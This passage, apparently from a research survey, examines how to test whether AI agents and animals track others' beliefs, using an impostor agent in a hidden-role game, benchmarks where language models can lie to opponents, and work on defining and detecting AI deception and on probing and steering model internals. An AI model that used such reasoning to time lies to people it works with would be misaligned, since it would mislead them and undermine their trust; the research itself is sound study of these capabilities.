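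The observer was less exact in ordinary episodes, where it overestimated how much distant swaps would affect the agents' next moves. A rule that changes matter less the further away they are would also produce a soft boundary like this. More surprisingly, an observer trained without any swaps made similar predictions. Rabinowitz and colleagues attribute this to training on competent agents with a limited view, not to any special feature of the network. But an observer would also make similar predictions if it had learned to predict moves from what each agent had come across so far, and that amounts to the rule about where somebody last saw an object.

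The basic observer predicts agents' behaviour, not their beliefs. Rabinowitz and colleagues also trained agents to report where they thought each object was, and trained an observer to predict those reports, including the false ones. The agents' moves do not depend on these reports. The researchers doubt that this method would scale, because it needs access to other agents' beliefs during training. They also note that their worlds were simple, that the observer had a complete view, and that they had not yet placed it inside an agent that must act among others.

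Nguyen and colleagues used similar observers to guide an assistant. An actor picks up a key and heads for the door of its favourite colour, which has meanwhile swapped places with another door. The assistant sees everything and can choose the actor's next move, but incurs a penalty for doing so. Actors reached their goal more often with an assistant, but an assistant that can see the door could give good directions without using the actor's false belief. Comparing two assistants with the same view is more informative. The assistant whose observer predicted actors more accurately intervened less and succeeded more often. However, the observers also predicted the actors' goals and intentions, and better predictions of those could explain the difference.

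### When a lie is worth half a point

*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test* (Ackerman, 2026) tests language models in a game between two teams of two, where they have to act on what others believe. The model reads how players enter and leave a room and move objects between containers, and is told which player must name the contents of one container. A right answer earns that player's team a point. Before the answer, the model may tell any player what a container holds, truthfully or not, ask any player what one holds, or pass. Telling and asking each carry a half-point penalty.

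If the teammate has to answer and would be right with probability p, passing earns p points on average. Telling the teammate the truth earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Telling is therefore better only if p is below 1/2, as when the teammate left before somebody swapped the objects. If somebody later swapped them back, the teammate's belief is true again and the model should pass. A model that tells the teammate whenever something moved in their absence would score half a point less in this case.

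A similar calculation applies to lies. If an opponent has to answer and would be right with probability q, passing gives the other team q points on average, while telling a lie that the opponent believes loses half a point. Lying is therefore worthwhile when the opponent left the room with a true belief but not when the opponent is already mistaken, so an agent that lies to opponents at every opportunity would do badly.

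Ackerman tested 28 models released since May 2024 on 26 scenarios, running each scenario ten times. A player that always chose the same one of the two plausible actions would score 50%. Models older than GPT-5 did no better than that unless they could reason in writing before acting. The most recent models matched ten human volunteers at modelling other players even without written reasoning, and the best models were nearly perfect when they could use it.

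When the models did not write out their reasoning, they tended to tell the teammate the answer whether or not the teammate needed it. This habit gets full marks whenever the teammate has a false belief, so in a test without true-belief scenarios, these models would have appeared to understand false beliefs.

Ackerman also made the stories harder by adding events that changed nobody's knowledge and by adding changes in what players knew or believed. For models that acted without written reasoning, the extra events had only small and inconsistent effects, but the extra changes in knowledge or belief lowered some scores. This suggests that the successful models kept some record for each player. That record could have been just a list of who last saw which object, since such a list would also need more updates with these added changes.

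The scenarios that call for lying most closely resemble what an impostor does. Reasoning models lied more often than the others, and at better moments. In a follow-up with models that did not reason in writing, the average score for strategic deception was 14.8%. Ackerman then replaced the story with a list of what each player knew and believed, and the score rose only to 28.6%. The margins of error are wide, but even models that no longer had to track beliefs mostly failed to lie when it would have helped them.

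Ackerman suggests that the models did not go on to realise that a lie would help. They may also have been unwilling to lie. The newest versions from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lied less than their predecessors, possibly because of character training. So an agent that misses a chance to lie may still know what its opponent believes. A well-timed lie does not prove that an agent tracks beliefs either, since Ackerman cannot rule out that the models matched the scene to stories of deception in their training data.

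Without written reasoning, none of the models did notably better than chance at recognising when they lacked information, for example when they had left the room and others had stayed behind. A similar weakness would hurt Red, who has to consider that Blue may have looked in unnoticed.

Newer models can do worse than older ones. *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (2026) uses a board game in which players pass coded clues to a teammate while opponents try to intercept them. Language models did worse than humans on key measures of play, and worse than simple programs that compare words by statistical similarity. The benchmark also adapts two classic psychology experiments to the game to test three theory-of-mind abilities. On these tests, leading reasoning models scored significantly lower than older models, and the gaps in their abilities resembled those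 of children under five. In Ackerman's game, recent models had the advantage, as did models that reasoned in writing. These results suggest that success on one such test is a poor guide to success on another.

### Answering a question and acting on the answer

Riemer and colleagues (2025) introduced the distinction between literal and functional theory of mind. Ackerman used the same scenarios to test both answering and acting in models that did not reason in writing.

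| What the model has to recognise | Acts after reading the story | Acts after reading a list of beliefs | Answers a question about the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether it knows the contents itself | 53.2% | 91.9% | 61.5% |
| Whether the teammate knows them | 89.3% | 98.1% | 95.0% |
| Whether the teammate's belief is true or false | 64.3% | 97.4% | 99.7% |

The bottom row shows the widest gap between acting on the story and answering a question about it. The models could almost always say what a mistaken teammate believed and act correctly when given a list of beliefs. They had trouble working out the belief, comparing it with the truth and choosing an action in one step. The gap may look larger than it is, because the question covered only false beliefs, while the action score includes the true-belief scenarios in which models told too much. The averages may also cover slightly different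 sets of models.

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger gap in household tasks. Two or more agents share a simulated home, but each knows different facts, can enter only certain rooms and can send only a few messages. One agent may know which cabinet an object belongs in, while only another can reach it. The agents succeed if everything ends up in the right state. Afterwards, they answer questions such as what state another agent thinks the fridge is in.

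On single attempts at the hard set of tasks, the seven models, which included GPT-5.4 and o3, completed about 5% of the tasks but answered an average of 45.0% of the belief questions correctly. No model completed any task in all three attempts, which is a much stricter standard. At a 5% success rate, three attempts in a row would all succeed only about once in 8,000 times (0.05³) if the attempts were independent.

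The gap between completing tasks and answering questions did not appear on the standard set, where the seven models averaged about 19% on both. Gemini-Flash completed 42.5% of the standard tasks but answered only 27.5% of the questions correctly. A program generated both sets from example tasks. For the hard set, 90% of the examples were tasks that current models had failed to complete, compared with 80% for the standard set. These examples were selected because models failed to complete the tasks, not because they failed to answer the questions, so the selection probably produced part of the gap. The scores are also consistent with a sample of only 40 tasks per set.

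Juneja and colleagues offer evidence that the failures involved other agents' knowledge. They kept only tasks that agents could complete when everyone knew everything, so difficulty in moving around or handling objects is an unlikely explanation. They examined 40 failures and attributed 37 to poor coordination over who knew what. In one, an agent revealed the right cabinet only after its partners had put the object in the wrong one. In tasks with private side goals, some agents announced theirs so early that others could block them, which would be a serious mistake for an impostor. But most of these tasks require recognising what a partner does not know, which is easier than recognising a mistaken belief, and none is fully adversarial.

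### Passing by a shortcut

Stories about Sally and Anne, and many variations on them, are probably in the training text of every large language model. As Ackerman recounts, Kosinski found in 2024 that GPT-4 solved 75% of a set of false-belief tasks, but Ullman had already shown that models did significantly worse after small changes that didn't affect the meaning of such stories. Ackerman designed the container game to be unlike anything in the training text, and searched a body of text to check this.

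In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) looked for shortcuts in eight theory-of-mind datasets. They had a language model propose simple answering rules from a small sample, then tried each rule on other questions. They counted a rule as a plausible shortcut if it did at least 20 percentage points better than random guessing or always giving the most common answer. They also measured how well surface features, such as option length, predicted the right answer. Four of the eight datasets had at least one of these two kinds of shortcut.

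Hi-ToM was the worst. It asks nested questions, such as where Nathan thinks Emma thinks Jack thinks the beans are. A simple rule is to name the place where the object was when the first person in the question (here, Nathan) left the scene. This rule answers 95% of the questions correctly, and 99% of those with three or four levels of belief.

This rule ignores Emma and Jack. Suppose Emma, Jack and Nathan all see the beans in a crate, and Jack leaves. Emma then moves the beans to an envelope while Nathan watches, and Nathan leaves too. Nathan knows that Emma saw Jack leave before the move, so the right answer is the crate, but the rule gives the envelope. Such stories must be rare in Hi-ToM for the rule to do so well.

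The rule probably explains a strange result that Sarangi and Salam report in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025). They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on Hi-ToM questions with one to three levels, rewarding it for right answers. The table gives its accuracy before and after training.

| Levels of belief in the question | Before training | After training on one to three levels |
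|---|---|---|
| One | 65.8% | 73.3% |
| Two | 48.3% | 77.5% |
| Three | 29.2% | 86.7% |
| Four (not in training) | 34.2% | 94.2% |

A model that reasoned through nested beliefs should find four levels the hardest. Sarangi and Salam conclude that the model they trained had instead exploited patterns in the dataset. When they trained it only on four-level questions, its accuracy on the simplest questions fell to 35.0%.

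The training did not carry over to new material either. Sarangi and Salam trained seven versions of the model on different combinations of three datasets, then tested them on another dataset, OpenToM. The trained models scored between 56.9% and 61.8%, and the untrained model scored 59.2%. The gains also did not carry over to a new question format. Training on two-option questions about conversations raised accuracy on such questions from 27.0% to 91.5%, but when the model had to list which characters knew something in the same kind of conversation, it scored 40.9%, compared with 43.0% before training.

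### Whether training can teach more than a shortcut

Zhong and colleagues later found shortcuts in four datasets, including all three that Sarangi and Salam used for training. Sarangi and Salam rewarded their model for correct answers, which it could get by using shortcuts. Zhong and colleagues trained a model of the same size and family on datasets that had passed their audit, also rewarding correct answers after written reasoning. They compared this with supervised training, in which the model learns to reproduce the correct answers directly.

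Reinforcement training on OpenToM questions about a single person's beliefs raised the model's accuracy on questions about what one person believes about another's beliefs from 45.7% to 74.3%. Supervised training raised it to 65.3%. In another test, the researchers made the smallest edits to the stories that would change the right answer, such as replacing "like" with "dislike". The reinforcement-trained model's accuracy on OpenToM fell from 89.1% to 81.2%, and the supervised model's fell from 83.1% to 66.0%. The reinforcement-trained model must therefore have been right on both versions of at least 70.3% of the stories (0.891 + 0.812 − 1), and the supervised model on both versions of at least 49.1%. A model that relied only on features the edits left unchanged would give the same answer to both versions of a story, so it could not be right on both.

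The evidence that the skill transfers between datasets is weaker. After reinforcement training on OpenToM, accuracy rose from 67.5% to 70.4% on one new dataset and from 62.0% to 71.0% on another, which is one of the four datasets with shortcuts. A dataset that passed the audit could also contain rules the language model never proposed. In about 15% of the reinforcement-trained model's errors, it reasoned correctly but chose the wrong answer, so an answer does not always follow from a belief, even outside games.

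These findings are compatible with those of Sarangi and Salam. Reward can teach a 7-billion-parameter model something more robust than a shortcut if the training data contain no easy shortcut. Training in a single game does not rule out easy shortcuts, so an impostor trained there by reward could learn one, such as the room rule. Zhong and colleagues tested only answers to questions about stories and scenes, so their results do not show whether similar training would improve an agent's choice of lies.

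### Agents that learned to deceive

None of these systems had learned to deceive in the game used to test it. The observers in the grid worlds predicted or helped other agents. Ackerman's language models could gain by lying but had no training on the container game. The household tasks reward cooperation. These experiments therefore don't show whether an agent trained as an impostor would pass a false-belief test in its own game.

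The case of the moved body could serve as a false-belief test. If Blue did not see Red drag the body from the storage room to the engine room, Red can let Blue lead the others to the empty storage room and then accuse Blue of making up the story. If Blue secretly watched from the doorway and Red noticed, Blue will lead the others to the engine room and accuse Red, so Red should tell its own version first. The experimenter would score Red's actions as well as what it says Blue believes, because Ackerman's models could describe a false belief and still choose the wrong action.

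The experimenter would also have to test simple rules on the same scenes, as Zhong and colleagues did with their datasets. The rule "speak first if anyone was near when I moved the body" would pass both scenes. It would fail in a scene where Blue stood nearby but faced the other way, or where Blue was far off but heard from White what had happened.

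## Changing what the opponent saw

Suppose Red does the same thing in two versions of a game, but Blue is facing Red in one and facing the wall in the other. The two versions call for different stories. An access manipulation uses this difference as a test. The experimenter changes only what another player could observe, then compares the agent's behaviour across the two versions.

### Two histories that differ in one observation

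Suppose the experimenter saves a game just before Red speaks and prepares two versions of the preceding events. Blue saw Red near the body in only one version. The map, votes, earlier statements and Red's own moves are the same in both.

Red needs a way to know which version it is in, such as the light on the camera. If its observation history were the same in both versions, any policy would act the same way in both. Red must also speak before Blue can act on what it saw. Otherwise Red could simply respond to Blue's accusation.

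Let h₁ be Red's history when Blue saw it and h₀ its history when Blue did not. The policy π gives each action a a probability after each history. The effect of Blue's view on Red is half the sum of the differences:

effect = ½ × Σₐ |π(a | h₁) − π(a | h₀)|

Statisticians call this the total variation distance. It is 0 if Red acts with the same probabilities in both versions and 1 if the actions Red might take in one version never occur in the other. A language model can say almost anything, so the experimenter first has to sort its statements into kinds. The probabilities below are invented.

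| What Red does | Blue saw Red | Blue did not see Red | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells its usual story | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Tells the changed story | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Accuses somebody else | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Stays silent | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |

The differences add up to 1, and the effect is half of that, 0.5. Someone who heard one of Red's statements could correctly guess which version it came from at most 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

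The distance measures the size of the change in Red's behavior but not its direction. A Red that told the changed story only when nobody had seen it would also get a high number, so the experimenter must also check which actions became more likely. Chance also pushes the estimate above zero. If Red chose between two stories by tossing a coin, 100 replays of each version would still give an effect of about 0.06 on average. Comparing two sets of replays of the same version shows how much of a measured effect is noise.

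The two Reds from the first example, one that estimates what Blue knows and one that follows the room rule, would produce these effects if they never acted at random.

| Pair of versions | Does Blue's view of Red change? | Red that estimates what Blue knows | Red that follows the room rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room empty: Blue watches by camera, or the camera is off | yes | 1 | 0 |
| Blue in the room: lights on, or lights out | yes | 1 | 0 |
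| Lights out: Blue in the room, or the room empty | no | 0 | 1 |

The last pair is a placebo. It changes something that usually goes along with being seen, but Blue sees nothing in either version. An experiment without such pairs would not detect the room rule's false alarms.

The two shots at the general in Rescue the General would also make a good pair to compare, but Aitchison and colleagues described that case without running it as a test. Rabinowitz and colleagues varied whether an agent could see a swap, but their observer only predicted moves and did not play a game itself.

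A matched pair alone does not solve the logical problem, because the repaired rule about lit rooms and camera lights would produce the same effects as the first Red in all three rows. Research on animals has gone furthest in addressing this problem.

### Chimpanzees competing for food

In *Chimpanzees know what conspecifics do and do not see* (2000), Hare, Call and colleagues had a subordinate and a dominant chimpanzee compete for two pieces of food. The dominant took nearly all the food it could see and reach. The subordinate often got food when it had the better view, for example when a piece lay on its own side of a barrier.

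That experiment varied what the dominant could see at the moment of choice, while Hare, Call and Tomasello's *Do chimpanzees know what conspecifics know?* (2001) varied what the dominant had seen earlier. The subordinate always watched a person put food on its side of one of two barriers. In the uninformed condition, the dominant's door stayed shut throughout. In the misinformed condition, the dominant saw the food go behind one barrier, but then its door closed and the person moved the food behind the other. Each condition had a control in which the dominant saw where the food ended up.

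The subordinate faced the same scene at every choice, with two barriers, a piece of food and a closed door across the room. The dominant's door opened only after the subordinate had started to enter or 30 seconds had passed, so the subordinate had to choose before seeing what the dominant would do.

Judging from the test statistics, eight of the nine subordinates got more food when the dominant lacked accurate information, and the ninth showed no difference, in both comparisons. The subordinates' behaviour did not change detectably over the four sessions, which counts against learning during the experiment. The dominants stayed back about equally often whether or not they had seen the final hiding place (7.6% and 11% of trials), so the subordinates had no obvious pattern in their rivals' behaviour to learn.

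Hare and colleagues also considered whether a dominant that watched the hiding might have looked intimidating. That could explain the result in the uninformed condition, but in the misinformed condition the dominant also watched, and the subordinate still went for the food more often than in the control. The earlier study had tested whether the dominant's stare signaled a claim to one barrier. When only the dominant could see the food, subordinates chose between the barriers at random.

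In a second experiment, one dominant watched the food being hidden. After a delay, the subordinate competed against either that dominant or another that had been out of the area. All seven subordinates that behaved differently in the two cases got more food when competing against the newcomer. The rule "hold back if the door was open during the hiding" cannot explain this difference, because the door was open in both cases. A record of which individual saw which object, like the registrations that Apperly and Butterfill propose, would be enough to explain it.

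In a third experiment, there were two pieces of food, and the dominant had seen only one of them in its final place. Subordinates showed no reliable preference for the other piece. Hare and colleagues think the second piece changed the nature of the competition. That is possible, but the subordinates still did not show the ability in a task that seems to need it just as much.

These results also don't show that chimpanzees track false beliefs. An uninformed dominant has to guess between the barriers, while a misinformed one should head for the wrong barrier, so a subordinate that understood the mistake could safely be bolder in the misinformed condition. The reported tests compare each condition only with its own control, not with the other condition. Teaching material from the Open University concludes that the chimpanzees distinguished informed rivals from uninformed ones but not uninformed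 from misinformed ones. *Chimpanzees know what others know, but not what they believe*, a later competitive experiment, similarly found that six-year-old children understood both ignorance and false belief, while chimpanzees understood only ignorance.

The same distinction applies to Red. Red can tell its usual story if Green doesn't know who did it, but does better to join in accusing White if Green wrongly believes that White did it. An experiment that only compares players who saw what happened with players who did not cannot show whether Red would do this.

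### The goggles test

*Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* (Lonardo, Putnik and colleagues, 2024) describes a test, proposed by the psychologist Cecilia Heyes in 1998, that removes the visible cue. An animal tries two pairs of goggles that differ only in colour and finds that it can see through one pair but not the other. It then meets somebody wearing one of the pairs. Nothing about the wearer reveals what they can see, so the animal has to rely on its own experience with the goggles.

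In 2019, Kano, Krupenye and colleagues combined this idea with a false-belief test in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*. They gave 47 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans about five minutes with a new cloth barrier. The cloth was see-through at close range for 24 of the apes and opaque for the other 23. The two barriers looked identical from a distance.

The next day, after a short reminder, all the apes watched the same video. An actor sees a figure in an ape costume hide an object in one of two boxes, and then goes behind a barrier of the same kind. The figure moves the object to the other box, then takes it out and leaves with it. The actor comes back and reaches towards a point between the boxes for six seconds. During the reach, an eye tracker recorded where each ape watching the video looked. Since neither box contains the object by then, an ape that looks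 at the box where it was first hidden is not simply looking where the object is.

For each ape, the score was

(time on the first box − time on the second box) / (time on both)

An ape that spent three seconds looking at the first box and one at the second would score 0.5. Thirty apes looked at at least one of the boxes. Those that knew the barrier as opaque looked longer at the first box, where the actor would wrongly expect to find the object, and the others showed no preference. The groups differed significantly in their scores (p = 0.033) but not in which box they looked at first (p = 0.46). With a standard correction for testing two measures, the difference in scores would narrowly miss the usual threshold for significance, so the evidence is suggestive but not strong.

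The design addresses the logical problem better than another control would. The actor's situation looked the same to both groups, and no ape had ever seen anyone act around such a barrier, so a rule learned from watching others would lead both groups to the same prediction. Only the apes' own experience of seeing or failing to see through the barrier could make their predictions differ.

Critics, including Lurz, can still reply that an ape may learn that the cloth blocks the line between an eye and an object, and then apply an old rule about how others behave when something blocks that line. According to Kano and colleagues, the rule would have to be that agents search in the last place to which they had a line of sight, given what the ape has learned about the barrier. They respond that the ape would still be learning how the barrier affects a viewer and transferring that from itself to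 another individual. However, they accept that further tests are needed to rule out this account, and that registrations could also explain the result, since the apes never had to handle a mistake about what an object was.

Tests on other animals have had mixed results. Lonardo and colleagues describe an earlier study in which chimpanzees did not use their experience of see-through masks when following a person's gaze, but did use their experience of see-through lids when stealing food. Lonardo and colleagues tested 92 pet dogs with tunnels that contained a transparent or an opaque screen. In the first of two experiments, 23 of 32 dogs went straight to the transparent tunnel when they wanted to watch the experimenter, so as a group they remembered which tunnel they could see through. But the dogs did not take the screens into account when judging what she could see, whether they were following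 her gaze or stealing a treat.

The goggles test would benefit from a memory check like the one used with the dogs. If Red fails the test, it may have forgotten what the barrier does, or it may remember but not apply that knowledge to Blue. Checking whether Red uses the barrier correctly for its own purposes can show which.

An artificial agent is in some ways an ideal subject for this test. *A Brain-Inspired Model of Theory of Mind* adapts an infant version, which uses blindfolds, to check an artificial model. The experimenter could add a new kind of tinted window to the map and let two identically trained copies of Red each stand behind it alone, with only one able to see out. If Blue later stood behind such a window as Red passed the body, the copy that had been able to see out should change its story. As with the camera, the developers could check that neither copy had watched another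 player near such a window.

### A thousand points for unseen food

In *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Labash, Aru and colleagues (2020) turned the food competition that Aru and Vicente had discussed earlier into a training task. A subordinate agent moves around a small grid that contains one piece of food and a dominant agent. The subordinate gains 1,000 points for eating food that the dominant cannot see, loses 1,000 for eating food that the dominant can see, and loses 0.1 points for each step. The dominant does not learn, and the penalty comes from the reward function, not from anything the dominant does.

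The researchers tested the agents on every permitted starting layout after training them for 20 million steps. The best agent ate the food in 93.38% of the layouts where it was safe and left it alone in 99.3% of those where it was not. It saw the grid from its own position and moved relative to the direction it faced. An agent that had a fixed, map-like view and moved by compass direction ate the safe food only 32.59% of the time.

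If we treat the choice as whether to eat, the effect on the best agent is 0.9338 − 0.007, or about 0.93. This compares averages over different layouts, but turning the dominant around and changing nothing else would probably give a similar number. By the measure above, the dominant's view has a very large effect on the agent.

A one-line formula would do slightly better. The dominant sees everything in the half of the grid in front of it, and no obstacles block its view. If it faces east, it sees the food when the food is further east than it is. For any direction, let d be an arrow of length 1 pointing where the dominant faces, and let r be the arrow from the dominant to the food. Leaving aside food exactly level with the dominant, the rule is

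eat if d · r < 0, and otherwise stay away

The product d · r is positive when the food is in front of the dominant and negative when it is behind. This rule does not depend on what the dominant remembers or expects. Labash and colleagues acknowledge that their agents could decide from the dominant's orientation and the food's position.

Another of their results confirms that this task does not depend on the past. They trained a version of the network without its memory layer to report, from the starting layout alone, whether the dominant could see the food. With the map-like view, it was more than 90% accurate after four passes through the data and later nearly perfect. A subordinate in the 2001 chimpanzee experiments could not have chosen well from a snapshot, because the scene was the same in every condition.

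To make the task depend on beliefs, a designer would have to let the dominant see the food, turn away and remember it. Under the existing rewards, the agent gains 1,000 points as soon as the dominant's back is turned, so training would teach it to ignore what the dominant remembers. The dominant should search where it last saw the food or where it believes the food to be, and some combinations of seeing, turning and moving should appear only in the test. Labash and colleagues call the skill only "level 0" perspective taking, because the agents needed thousands of episodes of practice on the same task, while chimpanzees and children need none.

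### Belief as what a player would have done

Matched pairs let researchers compare what an agent does with what it would have done after a different observation. Some researchers define belief with the same kind of comparison. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) applies definitions that Ward and other colleagues developed for causal games, which are diagrams of chance events, decisions and payoffs with arrows showing what influences what. Under these definitions, a player believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition is true, and would have acted differently had it observed that the proposition is false.

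The example is a small war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the signaller knows which. It either defends or retreats. A target sees this move and decides whether to attack. The target wants to attack only a weak signaller. The signaller gets 2 points if the target does not attack, plus 1 point for defending if it is strong or retreating if it is weak.

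In equilibrium, the signaller always defends and the target attacks only if it sees a retreat. A weak signaller gets 2 points for defending and would get 1 for retreating. When the weak signaller defends, the target doesn't attack. It would have done the same if it had observed that the signaller was strong, but would have attacked if it had observed that the signaller was weak. By the definition, the target therefore falsely believes that the signaller is strong.

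A signaller deceives a target if it intentionally causes the target's decision, the target has a false belief, and the signaller does not share that belief. Intention depends partly on what the signaller would do if the target were never going to attack. A weak signaller would then retreat and collect 3 points, so it defends in order to prevent the attack. All three conditions hold when the signaller is weak.

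"Always defend" is a constant policy, so a player could follow it without considering the target or even its own strength. The third condition holds almost by default because, by this definition, a signaller that does the same thing whatever it observes has no belief about its own strength. The intention concerns the target's decision to attack, not what the target thinks. Under these definitions, a player can deceive another without estimating the other's beliefs. That is reasonable for a definition of deception, but it leaves open whether the player tracks beliefs.

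The definition is useful for Red if the proposition is "Blue saw me". Red believes this if it acts as it would after observing that Blue saw it, and would act differently after observing that Blue did not. A matched pair tests whether this holds. The proposition "Blue believes I am guilty" is harder, because the definition reduces Blue's belief to how Blue would act. Red would then only need to respond to how Blue would act, which is all that sceptics grant chimpanzees can do.

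Sahbane and colleagues detect deception with a program that runs through every possible setting of the game, which they note might become intractable in larger games.

### What robust play requires

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a version of the claim that an agent must understand how its world works if it keeps choosing well however an experimenter changes that world. The result applies to an agent that knows how its environment has changed and keeps its regret low across a large set of changes. Regret is the expected reward that an agent gives up compared with the best policy. From such an agent's choices alone, one can reconstruct an approximate model of what causes what in the environment, and the model's errors shrink to zero as the agent approaches perfect play.

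The proof works by finding the points at which the best choice switches. Suppose Red earns one point for choosing the story that fits what Blue saw, and let p be the probability that Blue saw it. The experimenter announces that Blue will be blindfolded with probability r. The changed story is then the better choice as long as (1 − r)p is above 1/2. If Red switches to its usual story at r = 1/4, then

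(1 − 1/4) × p = 1/2, which gives p = 2/3

Red's choices reveal a probability, even though nobody has asked it for one. Repeating this with many changes and mixtures of changes recovers the rest of the causal model, including the parts Red cannot observe.

The theorem covers only tasks, such as predicting an outcome, in which the agent's decision does not change the part of the environment that its reward depends on. It does not cover lying at a meeting, because Red's story changes what Blue believes and how Blue votes. Richens and Everitt expect that the result can be extended to such cases, since the assumption mainly simplifies the proofs. The theorem also requires the agent to cope with changes to every variable in the environment, and nobody has shown that a game-playing agent can do this.

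Other theorems relax some of these conditions. *General agents contain world models* (2025) covers agents that pursue goals over several steps, but also shows that an agent that looks only one step ahead can be optimal without learning how its actions change the world. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves that agents with low average regret need belief-like memory when they see only part of their environment.

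The core of that argument is short. Suppose the right story works with probability 0.8 and the wrong one with probability 0.2. If Red tells the wrong story with probability w, its regret, as a share of the best possible result, is

w × (0.8 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.75w

A Red with a regret of 3% therefore tells the wrong story only 4% of the time. Suppose the camera light is on in half of Red's games, and Red needs to tell opposite stories when it is on and when it is off. If Red's memory is the same in both cases, it must use the same probabilities in both, and it will be wrong half the time. Its regret will be 37.5%, so a Red that does much better must remember whether the light was on.

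The argument depends on training or testing Red in both situations. Nayebi notes that no theorem of this kind can prove that an agent must distinguish states that its goals never test. If the camera was always off in training, a perfect training score doesn't show whether Red tracks the light.

All these results concern an agent's model of its environment, which includes the other players. A robust Red would need to know that being on camera leads to an accusation. What Blue saw affects what Blue believes, which affects what Blue says. If every change in the experiment affects what Blue saw, the sceptic's shortcut, a model that links what Blue saw directly to what Blue says, predicts just as well. The shortcut fails only if something changes Blue's belief without changing what Blue saw. For example, White might convince Blue that the figure near the body was Yellow.

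Even then, the theorems would not identify where in the network to look for a causal model. Richens and Everitt show that the policy carries the same information as a causal model. They do not show that a component of the network represents one, since an enormous table of the right actions would also meet their conditions.

### The missing experiment

Language models have not been tested in this way as thoroughly as chimpanzees have. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have changed what one player witnessed in a hidden-role game and measured how a language model's next lie changed, although such work may exist under another name. Ackerman came close by varying who was in the room when an object moved, but the models were not playing an impostor and were scored only on whether they picked the best action.

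*Belief Without Behavior* (2026) presents MOSAIC, a benchmark that could also be adapted for this kind of test. Two agents run by vision-language models, which take in images as well as text, meet in a simulated room with two similar boxes, one of which contains money. In the competitive version, the first agent tries to keep the second from choosing the box with the money, using only movement and facial or bodily expression. An experimenter could vary whether the second agent had seen the money go in. However, each agent receives a structured summary of beliefs and observations along with its view of the room. The experimenter would have to leave the other agent's beliefs out of the summary, or the test would measure only how well the first agent uses the information it is given.

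The experiment with Red could use four kinds of pair. In each, Red learns about the difference and speaks before anyone else has reacted.

| What differs between the two versions | Red that tracks Blue's belief | Red that watches the camera light | Red with a log of who saw whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue is at the camera screen, and the light is on or off | story changes | story changes | story changes |
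| Nobody is at the screen, and the light is on or off | no change | story changes | no change |
| Blue saw Red, and White does or does not convince Blue that it was Yellow | story changes | no change | no change |
| Blue is behind a new kind of window, which Red found see-through or opaque | story changes | no change | story changes if the log draws on Red's own experience |

The third pair is the most informative because the simple log fails on it. Red would have to hear White persuade Blue, so a sceptic could add a rule about persuasion to the log. To make that rule less plausible, the experimenter could follow Halina's recommendation for animals and vary the method, changing Blue's mind in several unrelated ways, such as with a faked photograph in one scene and a false confession from Yellow in another.

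Before interpreting Red's choices, the experimenter should ask a copy of Blue how strongly it suspects Red in each version. If Blue's suspicion hardly differs between versions, Red has no reason to change its story, so a small effect on Red's choices would not be evidence that Red fails to track Blue's beliefs. The window should have an invented name and no description, because a language model's training text covers one-way mirrors and tinted glass, and the model could answer from that knowledge instead of from its experience in the game.

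The result from a single pair could also depend on a quirk of its wording, so testing many scenes is better than replaying one many times. With 200 scenes, each played once in each version, the margin of error on the change in how often Red tells the changed story would be roughly ten percentage points. That is enough to detect a strong response to Blue's beliefs but not a weak one. The experimenter would also have to subtract the effect of the placebo pairs, since a model that reacts to any mention of a camera would otherwise appear to be tracking who is watching.

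## Reading and altering an agent's internal states

A Red agent that keeps a log of who saw whom can pass many of the tests that change what Blue saw. Researchers who can run Red's network themselves can also examine what it computes before Red speaks. They can read a quantity from the network with a linear probe and alter it by steering.

### How probes and steering work

A language model splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has a list of numbers called activations, usually thousands of them. To build a probe for Blue's suspicion, an experimenter runs Red through many games and saves the activations h at the last token before Red speaks. The experimenter labels each saved list, for example by whether a copy of Blue reported suspecting Red, and then finds the weights w and the constant b that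 bring this estimate closest to the labels:

estimate = σ(w · h + b)

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Red's network stays the same throughout.

Suppose the activations had only two numbers, and fitting gave w = (2, −1) and b = 0. If h is (0.6, 0.5), then w · h is 0.7 and the estimate is 0.67. To steer Red towards thinking that Blue suspects it less, the experimenter can subtract 0.36 × w from the activations while the network is running. This changes them to (−0.12, 0.86) and lowers the estimate to 0.25. That drop is guaranteed, because the experimenter chose the change to produce it. What Red says next is informative, because the later layers compute it from the altered activations.

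### Present but unused

A probe can read a quantity that the agent never uses. Suppose Red follows the room rule, but its activations also record the lights and the camera because both appeared in the text. A probe could give one point if Blue was in the room, one if the lights were on and two if the camera light was on. The total exceeds 1.5 exactly when Blue saw Red (assuming that the camera works in the dark). The probe would be perfectly accurate because it combines cues that Red's network only stores, but Red would still tell the wrong story in the camera and blackout cases.

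To catch this, experimenters test the probe on games that they did not use to fit it, preferably with new names, maps and ways of seeing. They also train an equally simple predictor on the raw inputs. In the example, this predictor would be as accurate as the probe, so the probe's accuracy would not be evidence that Red's network had worked out what Blue saw.

Hewitt and Liang proposed another check, the control task, in 2019. The experimenter gives each kind of input an arbitrary label and trains the same sort of probe to predict it. These labels are unrelated to anything the network learned, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised them. A probe is more trustworthy if it does much better on the real labels than on the arbitrary ones. But even a probe that passes all these checks shows only that the network contains the information.

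### Three models and three games

In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) used probes and steering on the open-weight language models Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. In their repeated matrix games, the model and an opponent each choose action A or B at the same time, and a table gives the points for each combination. The opponent picks its actions with fixed probabilities that the model has to infer. Their poker game extends Kuhn poker to three players, 20 cards and up to three rounds of betting.

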